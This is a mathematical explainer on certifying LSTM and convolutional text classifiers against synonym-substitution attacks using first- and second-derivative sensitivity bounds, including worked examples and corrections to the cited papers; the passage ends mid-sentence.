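# Sensitivity bounds as robustness certificates for LSTM and convolutional text classifiers

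## What a robustness certificate for a text classifier has to prove

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might classify a film review as positive or negative, or a question as belonging to one of ten topics. Neural networks do this accurately on ordinary text, but small changes of wording can make them misclassify it. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) shows a review of a comedy that a network classifies as positive with 71% confidence. Replacing five words, including "belated" with "overdue" and "congratulations" with "felicitations", changes the classification to negative. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) call a deliberate search for such rewordings an adversarial attack.

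A successful attack shows that the classifier is fragile on that review. If the attack fails, we learn very little, because some other rewording might have worked. A robustness certificate is a stronger result, a proof that, for one input, no change from a stated set alters the predicted class.

One way to prove robustness is with a sensitivity bound, which limits how strongly the network's output can respond to a change in its input. If the largest possible response is too small to erase the winning class's lead, no permitted change can overturn the prediction. Bouri and Saoud (2025) compute sensitivity bounds with a growth bound matrix, which bounds the network's first derivatives. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a smooth growth bound tensor, which bounds the second derivatives. Both papers cover long short-term memory (LSTM) networks and convolutional text classifiers,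 and the 2025 paper also covers a state space model called S4.

### From words to a class

Both networks start from a table that holds one vector, called an embedding, for every word in the vocabulary. Words with related uses tend to have embeddings that lie close together. Bouri and Saoud use ready-made GloVe embeddings, with 300 numbers per word, and keep them fixed while they train the rest of the network. A sentence of $N$ words becomes $N$ vectors $v_1, \dots, v_N$. The rest of the classifier is a function of these real-valued vectors, so it makes sense to speak of its derivatives.

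An LSTM processes the vectors in order and carries two running vectors along: the cell state $c_t$, which serves as its memory, and the hidden state $h_t$, which is its output at position $t$. At each position it first computes four intermediate vectors from the current word and the previous hidden state:

$$
\begin{aligned}
I_t &= \sigma(\Theta^{(I)} v_t + U^{(I)} h_{t-1} + b^{(I)}) \\
f_t &= \sigma(\Theta^{(f)} v_t + U^{(f)} h_{t-1} + b^{(f)}) \\
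o_t &= \sigma(\Theta^{(o)} v_t + U^{(o)} h_{t-1} + b^{(o)}) \\
g_t &= \tanh(\Theta^{(g)} v_t + U^{(g)} h_{t-1} + b^{(g)})
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\Theta$, $U$ and $b$ are weights that the network learns in training, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, whose values lie between 0 and 1. The network then updates its two states:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + I_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

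The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication, so the three sigmoid vectors, called gates, scale the entries they multiply. Entries of the old memory disappear where the forget gate $f_t$ is near 0 and survive where it is near 1. The input gate $I_t$ sets how much of the candidate content $g_t$ enters the memory, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory appears in the hidden state.

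These products make an LSTM hard to bound. Replacing a word at position $t$ changes both factors of $I_t \odot g_t$ and both factors of $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. The change then travels through $c_t$ and $h_t$ into every later position, where it affects both the forget gate and the old memory. In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) identify this multiplication as the challenge in verifying recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which include LSTMs.

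A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) is a pair of LSTMs, one running from first word to last and the other from last to first. Bouri and Saoud use the last hidden state from each direction to summarize the sentence.

The convolutional neural network (CNN) has no memory. It slides a window of $k$ words along the sentence and computes a weighted sum of the embeddings in each window. For filter number $i$ (one set of such weights) the result is

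$$z_i = \max_{t}\; \phi\Big(b_i + \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} W_{i,l}\cdot v_{t+l}\Big)$$

where $W_{i,l}$ holds the filter's weights for the $l$-th place in the window and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. In Bouri and Saoud's equations $\phi$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; the 2026 paper uses tanh, because it needs a second derivative to work with. The maximum over $t$ is max-pooling: of all the positions in the sentence, only the one with the strongest response counts. Both papers use windows of three, four and five words.

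Either way the sentence ends up as a single vector $z$. A final linear layer turns $z$ into one score per class, $s = Az + a$, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Classifiers often then convert the scores into probabilities, but this keeps their order, so a proof can work with the raw scores.

### The sentences a certificate has to cover

A certificate needs a stated set of changes. For the growth bound papers, as for much earlier work, it is the word-substitution set: all the sentences that one can obtain from the input by replacing any of its words with listed synonyms. If $\mathrm{Syn}(w)$ is the list for word $w$, the set is

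$$S(x) = \{\langle w'_1, \dots, w'_N\rangle : w'_i \in \mathrm{Syn}(w_i) \cup \{w_i\} \text{ for every } i\}$$

If every word in a 20-word sentence has 8 synonyms, each position has nine options, including the original word, and the sentence has $9^{20}$ variants, about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$. Classifying them all at a million per second would take about 385,000 years. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) report even more variants for real inputs, with a median of $10^{31}$ per review in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, and a maximum of $10^{271}$. A text of only 32 or 33 words with eight synonyms each would reach that median.

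Giving all synonyms the same vector would make a classifier perfectly robust to synonym substitution but nearly useless for sentiment, because chains of synonyms link words with opposite meanings. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, Jia and colleagues found that these chains put 19,122 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The lists of allowed replacements differ from paper to paper. Bouri and Saoud take the 8 nearest words within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 among the GloVe vectors. Jia and colleagues take 8 neighbours in a different embedding, one that keeps antonyms apart, and at test time they also use a language model to drop replacements that read as nonsense. A certificate for one list does not prove robustness for another, and it does not show that the listed words preserve the meaning of the sentence.

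### Margin, certificate and bound

Let $y$ be the class that the network predicts on the original sentence $x$. The margin over a rival class $j$ is the difference in scores, $m_j(x) = s_y(x) - s_j(x)$. A certificate for $x$ is a proof that $m_j(x') > 0$ for every rival $j$ and every sentence $x'$ in the word-substitution set. It proves only that the prediction is stable, so a network that wrongly classifies a review as negative under every allowed substitution can still have a valid certificate for that review.

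Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the review a score of 2.0 for "positive" and 1.2 for "negative", a margin of 0.8. Suppose also that no substitution can move either score by more than a cap of 0.3. Then the positive score stays at or above 1.7, the negative score stays at or below 1.5, and the prediction cannot change. A cap of 0.5 would not prove this, since the positive score might fall to 1.5 while the negative score rises to 1.7. The cap must be below half the margin, here 0.4, because in the worst case both scores move towards each other.

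That worst case may never occur. If every substitution that lowers the positive score lowers the negative score by the same amount, the margin stays at 0.8 however much the two scores change. Separate caps on the two scores cannot account for this, but a cap on the change in the margin would, and it only has to be smaller than the whole margin.

Other methods directly compute a lower and an upper limit for each score. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, certify an input when the lower limit of the correct class exceeds the upper limit of every rival. In their worked example, the lower limit is 0.18 and the highest rival limit is 0.21, so the input is not certified. They then split the range of one neuron inside the network into a negative and a positive half and recompute the limits for each. The tighter limits pass the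 test in both halves, with 0.23 against 0.19 in one and 0.27 against 0.17 in the other, so the same sentence is now certified for the same network.

A bound is *sound* if it is never smaller than the quantity it bounds, and a sound bound is *tight* if it is also close to that quantity. A loose bound leaves some robust inputs without a certificate, as in the first half of Lin and Hong's example. An unsound bound is worse because a proof that relies on it proves nothing, and the error can be easy to miss. One existing verifier fits flat planes above and below a curved surface by looking at sample points. Lin and colleagues point out that the surface can cross such a plane between the samples, so the tool has to check for intersections afterwards and shift the plane if it finds one. Similarly, the largest response observed in a million trials is only an estimate of a network's sensitivity, not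 a bound, because an untested input could produce a larger response.

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* that finding the exact distance from a text to the nearest change of class is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for networks of realistic size. Most verifiers therefore use loose bounds and return "unknown" when they find no proof. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call such verifiers incomplete in *NLP Verification*.

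### Why the proof works on a box

The allowed word substitutions form a finite set of points in embedding space, but a bound on derivatives must also cover the space between those points. Bouri and Saoud's argument uses the mean value theorem, by which the change in an output between two inputs equals the slope at some point on the straight line between them, multiplied by the difference between the inputs. The bound on the slope must therefore hold along the whole line, even though no words lie between the vectors for "film" and "movie". This requires enclosing the points in a solid region and bounding the network's slope throughout it.

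Jia and colleagues enclose the permitted sentences in the smallest box whose sides are parallel to the axes. For each position in the sentence and each coordinate of the embedding, they record the lowest and highest values among the permitted words. This takes little computation. In the 20-word example with 300 coordinates, 6,000 pairs of numbers define a box that contains all $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ sentences, so a proof that holds for the whole box also holds for every sentence.

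A classifier can be robust to every allowed word substitution and still fail certification over the box, because the box also contains points that don't correspond to any sentence. In a two-dimensional example, the original word is at $(0,0)$, its only synonym is at $(1,1)$, and the network's margin at $(p,q)$ is $0.8 + p - q$. Both words have a margin of 0.8, but the corner $(0,1)$ has a margin of $-0.2$, so no sound method can certify the box, even though no word lies at that corner. The convex hull, which is the smallest convex region containing the points, would avoid the problem here because it is the line segment between the two words. Casadio and colleagues consider the hull the ideal shape but computationally infeasible in high dimensions. They also observe that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences.

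A region that fits the words poorly reduces the number of inputs that can be certified. Jia and colleagues had their network learn a transformation of the word vectors and drew the boxes after applying it, so that neighbouring words would fill the boxes better. Their CNN reached a certified accuracy of 72.5% on development data with this method, but no more than 52.2% without the transformation or with the boxes drawn before it.

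The other common choice is a ball around the original text, whose shape depends on how distance is measured. Under Euclidean distance, the ball is round. If distance means the largest change in any single coordinate, it is a cube, and in high dimensions the cube's corners lie far outside the round ball of the same radius. With 300 coordinates and a radius of 0.5, the corners are $0.5 \times \sqrt{300}$, or about 8.7, from the centre. That is about 17 times the largest distance that Bouri and Saoud's rule allows for a synonym.

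Some of the extra points are real words that are not on the list, and a proof for the region covers those too. For some IMDB reviews, La Malfa and colleagues could certify a region so large that any other word in the vocabulary could replace one word in the review without changing the predicted class.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Ideally, an evaluation would report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every permitted substitution. Computing it by enumeration is infeasible, but two other measures bound it. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are correctly classified and have a certificate, is a lower bound because some robust inputs lack a proof. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack. This gives an upper bound, since the attack may have missed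 a substitution that causes an error.

Jia and colleagues measured both on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Their attack was a genetic algorithm that recombined a population of 60 variants of a review over 40 rounds. Their certificates came from interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network. The results below are for their CNN under three kinds of training, with the undecided reviews found by subtraction.

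| Training of the CNN | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Undecided reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising the worst-case bound | 74.2% | 75.0% | 8 |
| Normal training | 0.1% | 7.9% | 78 |
| Adding randomly reworded copies | 0.3% | 35.2% | 349 |

In the first row, the two limits are nearly equal, so robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. In the last row, the attack figure alone suggests that random rewording made about a third of the reviews robust, but the certificates prove this for almost none of them. The data don't show whether the bounds were too loose or the attack too weak, and Jia and colleagues consider both possible. For the first network, the attack took over three hours on the 1,000 reviews, while the certificates took five seconds.

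Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are lower and upper limits on the same robust accuracy only if they refer to the same test inputs and the same substitutions. Papers do not always distinguish the two. Bouri and Saoud claim 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, and Bouri and colleagues claim 90.7% on a set of Yahoo questions, but in both results tables these numbers are accuracies under an attack called PSO. The 2026 paper also computes them only over sentences that the network already classified correctly, which raises the figure further above robust accuracy on the full test set.

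### The Lipschitz constant

The oldest way to express a cap on sensitivity is a single number for the whole network. A number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of a function $F$ if, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$ in the domain,

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

so that the output moves by at most $L$ times the distance the input moves. If $L = 3$ and no substitution moves the input by more than 0.1, no score moves by more than 0.3 (measuring the output by its largest change in any one score), which is the cap from the two-class example. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) takes this route for recurrent networks. It builds on a line of work that includes LipSDP, a method that uses convex optimisation to compute a guaranteed upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of a feed-forward network.

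The bars $\|\cdot\|$ stand for a norm, a measure of a vector's size, and the value of $L$ depends on which norms one picks for the input and the output. Let $F$ add up the 300 coordinates of one word vector. The smallest valid $L$ is 300 if the size of a change is the largest change in any coordinate, $\sqrt{300}$ (about 17.3) if it is the Euclidean length, and 1 if it is the sum of the absolute changes. If every coordinate increases by 0.01, all three give a cap of 3, which is exactly how far the output moves. If only one coordinate increases by 0.01, the caps are 3, 0.17 and 0.01, and the output moves by 0.01.

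## Bounding the first derivatives: the growth bound matrix

A Lipschitz constant applies the same factor to a change in any input coordinate. A network may respond strongly to one coordinate of a word vector and barely to another, so the constant must be large enough to cover the strongest response. The growth bound matrix (GBM) instead has a separate entry for each pair of an output and an input coordinate.

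Let $F$ be a function with $n_x$ inputs and $n_y$ outputs, and let $X$ be the set of inputs under study. A matrix $M$ with $n_y$ rows and $n_x$ columns is a GBM for $F$ on $X$ if

$$\left|\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right| \le M_{ij} \quad \text{for all } i, j \text{ and all } x \in X.$$

Any matrix with larger entries is also a GBM, so the definition requires the bound to be sound but not tight. Bouri and colleagues use the same definition.

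### What the matrix guarantees

If the input changes from $x$ to $x + \delta$, output $i$ moves by at most a weighted sum of the coordinate changes:

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_{j=1}^{n_x} M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

Suppose row $i$ of the matrix is $(3,\ 0.1)$, the first coordinate changes by 0.01 and the second by 0.5. The cap is $0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08$. A Lipschitz constant computed from the same row gives a cap between 1.50 and 1.55, depending on the norm, because the factor of 3 also applies to the second coordinate.

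Bouri and Saoud prove the guarantee with the mean value theorem. For some point $z$ on the straight segment from $x$ to $x + \delta$,

$$F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n_x} \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(z)\,\delta_j .$$

Each derivative at $z$ is at most $M_{ij}$ in absolute value, wherever $z$ is. The inequality follows because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values.

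This only works if $z$ belongs to $X$, so the whole segment has to lie in $X$. For example, a function of one variable might equal 0 on $[0,1]$, rise to 5 between 1 and 2, and stay at 5 on $[2,3]$. If $X$ consists of the two flat intervals, the slope is zero throughout $X$ and $M = 0$ satisfies the definition, yet the output differs by 5 between the intervals. Bouri and Saoud's proposition requires only that the two inputs lie in $X$, and their proof assumes that $z$ does too. This assumption holds when $X$ is a box, because a box contains the segment between any two of its points.

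### The origin in control theory

Control engineers use similar bounds to find which states a system can reach from an uncertain starting state. *Interval Reachability Analysis* (Meyer, Devonport and Arcak, 2021) describes several ways to enclose those states in a box. One is to simulate the system once from the centre of the box of possible starting states and bound how far neighbouring trajectories can spread from the simulated one. Bouri and Saoud adapt their bound on the LSTM's cell state from this book.

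*TIRA* (Meyer, Devonport and Arcak, 2019) states the condition for continuous-time systems. Its matrix bounds the absolute values of the off-diagonal derivatives, but its diagonal entries only have to bound the derivatives themselves, which may be negative. This matters for a system such as $\dot{x} = -x$, whose trajectories all converge. With a diagonal entry of $-1$, the computed box shrinks to about 37% of its width after one unit of time, whereas with the absolute value, $+1$, it would grow to about 2.7 times its width. An LSTM cell maps inputs to outputs in a single step, so there is no rate of convergence to exploit, and the GBM uses absolute values everywhere.

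Meyer and colleagues also assume an invariant region, one that the system never leaves. Something similar comes up with LSTMs, because each cell passes its states to the next.

### The derivatives of one LSTM cell

Bouri and Saoud compute the matrix $M$ for a single cell. Its inputs are the word vector $v_t$, the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and the previous cell state $c_{t-1}$, and its output is the new hidden state $h_t$. With 300 numbers per word and their hidden size of 64, the cell has 428 inputs and 64 outputs, so $M$ has 27,392 entries.

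Let $T_o$, $T_f$, $T_I$ and $T_g$ be the pre-activations, the numbers to which the cell applies the sigmoid or tanh. For entry $i$ of the hidden state and coordinate $j$ of the word vector, the product and chain rules give the following (the gates and states all refer to entry $i$, so the formulas omit that index):

$$
\begin{aligned}
\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial v_j} &= \Theta^{(o)}_{ij}\,\sigma'(T_o)\tanh(c_t) + \sigma(T_o)\tanh'(c_t)\,\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial v_j} \\
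\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial v_j} &= \Theta^{(f)}_{ij}\,\sigma'(T_f)\,c_{t-1} + \Theta^{(I)}_{ij}\,\sigma'(T_I)\tanh(T_g) + \Theta^{(g)}_{ij}\,\sigma(T_I)\tanh'(T_g)
\end{aligned}
$$

For a coordinate of the previous hidden state, the weights $U$ replace $\Theta$. For a coordinate of the previous cell state, the derivative is $\sigma(T_o)\,\sigma(T_f)\tanh'(c_t)$ if the coordinate is entry $i$, and zero otherwise, because no other entry of the previous cell state feeds into entry $i$ of the new one. Bouri and Saoud use the nonzero formula for every pair. This is sound, but it puts 4,096 positive numbers into a block where only 64 derivatives can differ from zero.

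### Boxes for the hidden state and the cell state

All these derivatives vary with the inputs, so bounding them requires a range for every input. The box around the permitted words supplies the ranges for $v_t$. Bouri and Saoud call the other two boxes $\mathbf{H}$ and $\mathbf{C}$ and give no numbers for them. These two boxes must contain every state that the earlier words, or their permitted replacements, can produce. Limits recorded over a sample of reviews would not guarantee this.

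Each entry of the hidden state lies in $[-1, 1]$, because it is a sigmoid times a tanh. The cell state has no fixed limit. At each word, the LSTM multiplies each entry of the cell state by a number between 0 and 1, then adds a number between $-1$ and $1$. An entry that starts at zero can therefore approach $t$ in absolute value after $t$ words. Bouri and Saoud allow up to 512 words on IMDB, so the safe range for the cell state entering the last cell is $[-511, 511]$.

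A tighter bound is often possible. If the weights and the other two boxes keep a forget gate at or below some $\varphi < 1$, the corresponding memory entry always stays below $1/(1-\varphi)$ in size. With $\varphi = 0.9$ the limit is 10, however long the review.

### Computing an entry of the matrix

Interval arithmetic then combines the ranges. To add two ranges, one adds their lower limits and their upper limits. To multiply them, one computes the four products of their limits and keeps the smallest and the largest. The calculation for one entry goes as follows:

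1. Bound the pre-activations. Each is a weighted sum, so its highest value takes the top of an input's range where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative. Its lowest value takes the opposite ends.
2. Bound the activations and their slopes. The sigmoid and tanh both increase, so the limits of a pre-activation give the limits of the activation directly. Their slopes peak at zero, at 0.25 and 1, and fall away on both sides. The largest slope is therefore at the point of the range closest to zero, and the smallest is at the end farthest from it.
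3. Bound the new cell state $c_t$, then $\tanh(c_t)$ and $\tanh'(c_t)$.
4. Bound the derivative of the cell state, term by term.
5. Put these ranges into the formula for the derivative of $h_t$. The entry of $M$ is the larger of the two limits in absolute value.

Now take a cell in which $v$, $h_{t-1}$ and $c_{t-1}$ are single numbers, all the weights are 1 and all the biases are 0. Let $v$ and $h_{t-1}$ range over $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and $c_{t-1}$ over $[-1, 1]$. All four pre-activations equal $T = v + h_{t-1}$. The figures below are calculated from the formulas, not taken from the paper.

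| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ | −1 | 1 |
| $\sigma(T)$ | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| $\sigma'(T)$ | 0.197 | 0.250 |
| $\tanh(T)$ | −0.762 | 0.762 |
| $\tanh'(T)$ | 0.420 | 1 |
| $c_t$ | −1.288 | 1.288 |
| $\tanh(c_t)$ | −0.859 | 0.859 |
| $\tanh'(c_t)$ | 0.263 | 1 |
| $\partial c_t / \partial v$ | −0.327 | 1.171 |
| $\partial h_t / \partial v$ | −0.454 | 1.071 |

The last upper limit is $0.25 \times 0.859 + 0.731 \times 1 \times 1.171$, so the entry of $M$ for $v$ is about 1.07.

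Bouri and Saoud use a different rule for step 3. They take the value of $c_t$ at the centre of the box and, for each input, add and subtract the derivative times the full width of that input's range. The printed rule omits absolute values, so a negative derivative would make the interval too narrow, and an implementation has to add them. Half-widths, which *TIRA* uses, would be enough, because no point in the box is further than that from the centre in any input. With absolute values, the example gives an entry of about 1.11 using full widths and about 1.10 using half-widths. Multiplying and adding the ranges directly, as in the table, gives a slightly tighter bound than either.

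### Why the bound exceeds the true maximum

A search over the same box finds that the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to $v$ has a maximum absolute value of about 0.451, near $T = 0.34$ and $c_{t-1} = 0.70$. The bound of 1.07 is sound but about 2.4 times too large.

This happens because interval arithmetic bounds each factor separately, although all the gates receive the same input. The upper limit of 1.171 for the cell state's derivative combines a gate value of 0.731, which requires $T = 1$, with a tanh slope of 1, which requires $T = 0$. The final step similarly combines $\tanh(c_t) = 0.859$, which requires $c_t = 1.288$, with $\tanh'(c_t) = 1$, which requires $c_t = 0$. No input satisfies both conditions in either pair. In a trained cell the four pre-activations differ, but they still depend on the same 364 numbers, so a similar mismatch remains.

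Both steps contribute to the gap. The true maximum of the cell state's derivative is 0.844. Using it in the last step instead of 1.171 lowers the entry from 1.07 to 0.83. The rest of the excess comes from the last step.

Cutting the box into pieces and taking the worst result can tighten the bound, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In the example, cutting all three ranges in half does not lower the entry, because the piece where all three inputs are positive still gives 1.07. Cutting each range into quarters lowers it to 0.79 but makes 64 pieces. For a cell with 428 inputs, halving every range would make $2^{428}$ pieces.

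Control engineers face the same trade-off. Meyer and colleagues warn that interval arithmetic tends to give overly conservative bounds on how trajectories respond to their starting state. *Sampled-data reachability analysis using sensitivity and mixed-monotonicity* (2018) introduced their alternative, which samples those responses and then searches for a counterexample to the bounds found so far. The resulting bounds are much closer to the true values but aren't guaranteed to hold, so a certificate cannot use them.

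The interval bound becomes much looser when the cell state has a wide range. If $c_{t-1}$ ranges over $[-511, 511]$ in the example, the entry for $v$ rises to about 94, while the true maximum stays at 0.451. A large $c_{t-1}$ makes $c_t$ respond steeply to the word, but it also pushes $c_t$ out to where tanh is almost flat. The calculation multiplies the steepest response by the steepest slope of tanh, even though the two don't occur together.

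Some of this excess comes from the way the formula is written. In the example, $c_t = \sigma(T)\,(c_{t-1} + \tanh T)$, and using this to eliminate $c_{t-1}$ turns the derivative into

$$\sigma(T)\big(1-\sigma(T)\big)\big[\tanh(c_t) + c_t\tanh'(c_t)\big] + \sigma(T)^2\tanh'(T)\tanh'(c_t).$$

The product in front of the bracket is at most 0.25, and the bracket is at most 1.20. In the second term, $\sigma(T)^2\tanh'(T)$ is at most 0.307 and the remaining slope is at most 1. So the entry is at most about 0.61, whatever the range of the cell state. The same substitution works for an ordinary cell, since $f_t \odot c_{t-1} = c_t - I_t \odot g_t$, and $c_t \tanh'(c_t)$ never exceeds 0.45. Bouri and Saoud's formula doesn't use this substitution, so their entries for the word vector depend heavily on how tightly one can bound the cell state.

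### The convolutional network and S4

The convolutional network needs no boxes for internal states. Its filters compute weighted sums, neither ReLU nor tanh has a slope above 1, and max-pooling passes on the response of a single window. The derivative of filter $i$'s output with respect to an input coordinate can therefore be no larger than the largest weight that can meet that coordinate. For coordinate $p$ of the word at position $s$,

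$$M_{i,(s,p)} = \max_{l}\ |W_{i,l,p}|,$$

where $l$ runs over the places that the word can occupy in a window of the filter. A word in the middle of a sentence can occupy all $k$ places. The first word can only occupy the first.

Bouri and Saoud's printed version of this formula is looser. Its index moves through the flattened input one number at a time when it should move one word at a time, so the maximum includes weights for other embedding coordinates. After the first $k$ words, every coordinate gets the largest weight in the whole filter. If a filter has a weight of 0.9 for one embedding coordinate and nothing above 0.01 for another, the printed formula assigns 0.9 to both. The bound is still sound, but it no longer distinguishes between coordinates, which was the reason for using a matrix.

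ReLU and max-pooling are not differentiable everywhere, so the mean value theorem does not apply directly. The guarantee still holds, because a maximum over windows cannot change by more than the largest change in any single window's response. This argument also gives a tighter cap than the matrix does. Suppose each word has a one-number embedding, a filter spans three words with all weights equal to 1, and each embedding in a 20-word sentence changes by up to 0.1. The matrix has a 1 for each of the 20 words, which gives a cap of 2.0. But each window contains only three words, so the output can change by at most 0.3.

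The S4 state space model has a linear cell, with $h_t = \tilde{A}h_{t-1} + \tilde{B}v_t$ and output $y_t = \tilde{C}h_t + \tilde{D}v_t$, so its derivatives are constants and bounding them requires no box. The matrix $M$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $\tilde{C}\tilde{B} + \tilde{D}$ for the word vector and of $\tilde{C}\tilde{A}$ for the previous state.

### Which Lipschitz constants follow from the matrix

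In an appendix, Bouri and Saoud claim that the largest entry of $M$ is a Lipschitz constant of $F$. Whether this is true depends on the norms. It holds if the input change is measured in $\ell_1$ (the sum of the absolute changes) and the output change in $\ell_\infty$ (the largest absolute change in any coordinate). The guarantee caps the change in output $i$ at $\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|$, which is at most the largest entry of $M$ times $\sum_j |\delta_j|$, the $\ell_1$ size of the input change.

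It fails if we measure both in $\ell_\infty$. For the two-coordinate sum $F(x) = x_1 + x_2$, the smallest GBM is the row $(1,\ 1)$, whose largest entry is 1, but the Lipschitz constant is at least 2. The correct constant in this norm is the largest row sum, because each $|\delta_j|$ can be as large as the $\ell_\infty$ size of the change and the contributions add up.

The proof in the appendix uses $\ell_\infty$ for the output but doesn't specify a norm for the input. It then replaces the size of the gradient with the largest partial derivative, which is valid only if the input norm is $\ell_1$.

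If input and output changes are both measured by Euclidean length, the constant is the spectral norm of $M$, the largest factor by which $M$ can stretch a vector. Let $|\delta|$ be the vector of absolute input changes. The absolute change in each output is at most the corresponding entry of $M|\delta|$, so the length of the output change is at most the length of $M|\delta|$. That length is at most the spectral norm times the length of $\delta$.

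| Norm on the input | Norm on the output | Lipschitz constant from $M$ | Value for $x_1 + x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ | largest entry | 1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_\infty$ | largest row sum | 2 |
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$ | spectral norm | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |

The main guarantee does not rely on the appendix, so certificates that use the full matrix are unaffected. But multiplying only the largest entry of $M$ by an $\ell_\infty$ radius could give a cap that is too small, by a factor of up to 428 for a cell with 428 inputs.

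## Bounding the second derivatives: the smooth growth bound tensor

A GBM records the steepest slope that a network can have anywhere in the domain, but not how quickly the slope changes from one input to the next. Second derivatives measure that change, and the smooth growth bound tensor (S-GBT) bounds them. For a function $F$ and a domain $X$ as before, Bouri and colleagues call a three-index array $T$ an S-GBT if

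$$\left|\frac{\partial^2 F_i}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}(x)\right| \le T_{ijk} \quad \text{for all } i, j, k \text{ and all } x \in X.$$

An entry with $j = k$ limits how fast the response to a coordinate changes as that coordinate moves, and an entry with $j \ne k$ limits how much one coordinate can alter the response to another. For example, if $F(x) = x_1x_2$, raising either coordinate by 1 from $(0,0)$ leaves the output at 0, but raising both by 1 takes it to 1. The mixed second derivative, which is 1 here, measures this interaction.

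The tensor is much larger than the matrix. For the LSTM cell with 428 inputs and 64 outputs, $T$ has about 11.7 million entries, although nearly half are duplicates because the order of differentiation does not matter.

### The proposition and its proof

Bouri and colleagues combine the two bounds. If the input changes from $x$ to $x + \delta$, their Proposition 1 caps the change in output $i$ by a linear term and a quadratic term:

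$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_{j} M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac12 \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

The proof uses Taylor's theorem, which extends the mean value argument by one order. For some point $\xi$ on the segment from $x$ to $x+\delta$,

$$F_i(x+\delta) = F_i(x) + \sum_j \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\,\delta_j + \frac12\sum_{j,k}\frac{\partial^2 F_i}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}(\xi)\,\delta_j\delta_k .$$

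The first derivatives are evaluated at the original input $x$, and only the second derivatives are evaluated at the unknown point $\xi$. The proof then replaces each first derivative with its bound in $M$ and each second derivative with its bound in $T$. The segment must lie in $X$, as it did for the GBM, and $F$ must be twice differentiable along it.

### What curvature has to do with several substitutions

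Bouri and colleagues justify the second-order term by arguing that word substitutions interact. They contrast PWWS, which replaces words one at a time, with PSO, which searches over combinations and can find replacements that have little effect individually but change the class together. They argue that these interactions show up in the second derivatives, so a network with a small $T$ should resist them better.

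The first half of this is easy to make precise. Let $a$ and $b$ be the input changes from two substitutions. Their interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, and integrating the second derivatives over the region between the four inputs gives

$$\big|F_i(x+a+b) - F_i(x+a) - F_i(x+b) + F_i(x)\big| \le \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|a_j||b_k| .$$

So $T$ does cap the interaction, and for small changes it gives a much better cap than one can get from $M$.

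A first-order certificate still covers interactions between inputs, because the GBM guarantee holds for every $\delta$ whose segment stays in the domain, including one that changes every word at once. For the function $x_1x_2$ on the unit square, $M$ is the row $(1,\ 1)$. When both coordinates go from 0 to 1, the bound on the output change is 2 and the actual change is 1.

### The stated bound is never tighter than the GBM bound

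For a given network, Proposition 1 cannot yield the tighter certified robustness that Bouri and colleagues claim for their method. Its linear term is the GBM bound, which is already sound by itself because $M$ bounds the slope at every point of the domain. The quadratic term is never negative, so adding it loosens the bound or, when the term is zero, leaves it unchanged.

Penalizing $T$ during training might still produce a network that is easier to certify, but experiments would have to show that it does.

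### Using the gradient at the actual input

Taylor's theorem does contain a bound that can be tighter. The loss comes from replacing the slope at $x$, which one can compute exactly, with the worst slope in the domain. If we leave it alone, we get

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \Big|\sum_{j} \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}(x)\,\delta_j\Big| + \frac12 \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k| .$$

This local version also keeps the signs of the derivatives, so responses to different coordinates can cancel.

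For example, the function $F(x) = \tanh(x)$ has a largest slope of 1 and a largest second derivative of about 0.770 on the whole real line. If the input rises from 1 to 1.5, the bounds are as follows.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Actual change | 0.144 |
| Local version, with the slope of 0.420 at the input | 0.306 |
| GBM bound alone | 0.500 |
| Proposition 1 | 0.596 |

For larger changes, the quadratic term dominates. In this example, the local version is tighter than the GBM bound for changes up to about 1.5 and looser beyond that.

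In general, ignoring any cancellation of signs, the local version wins if

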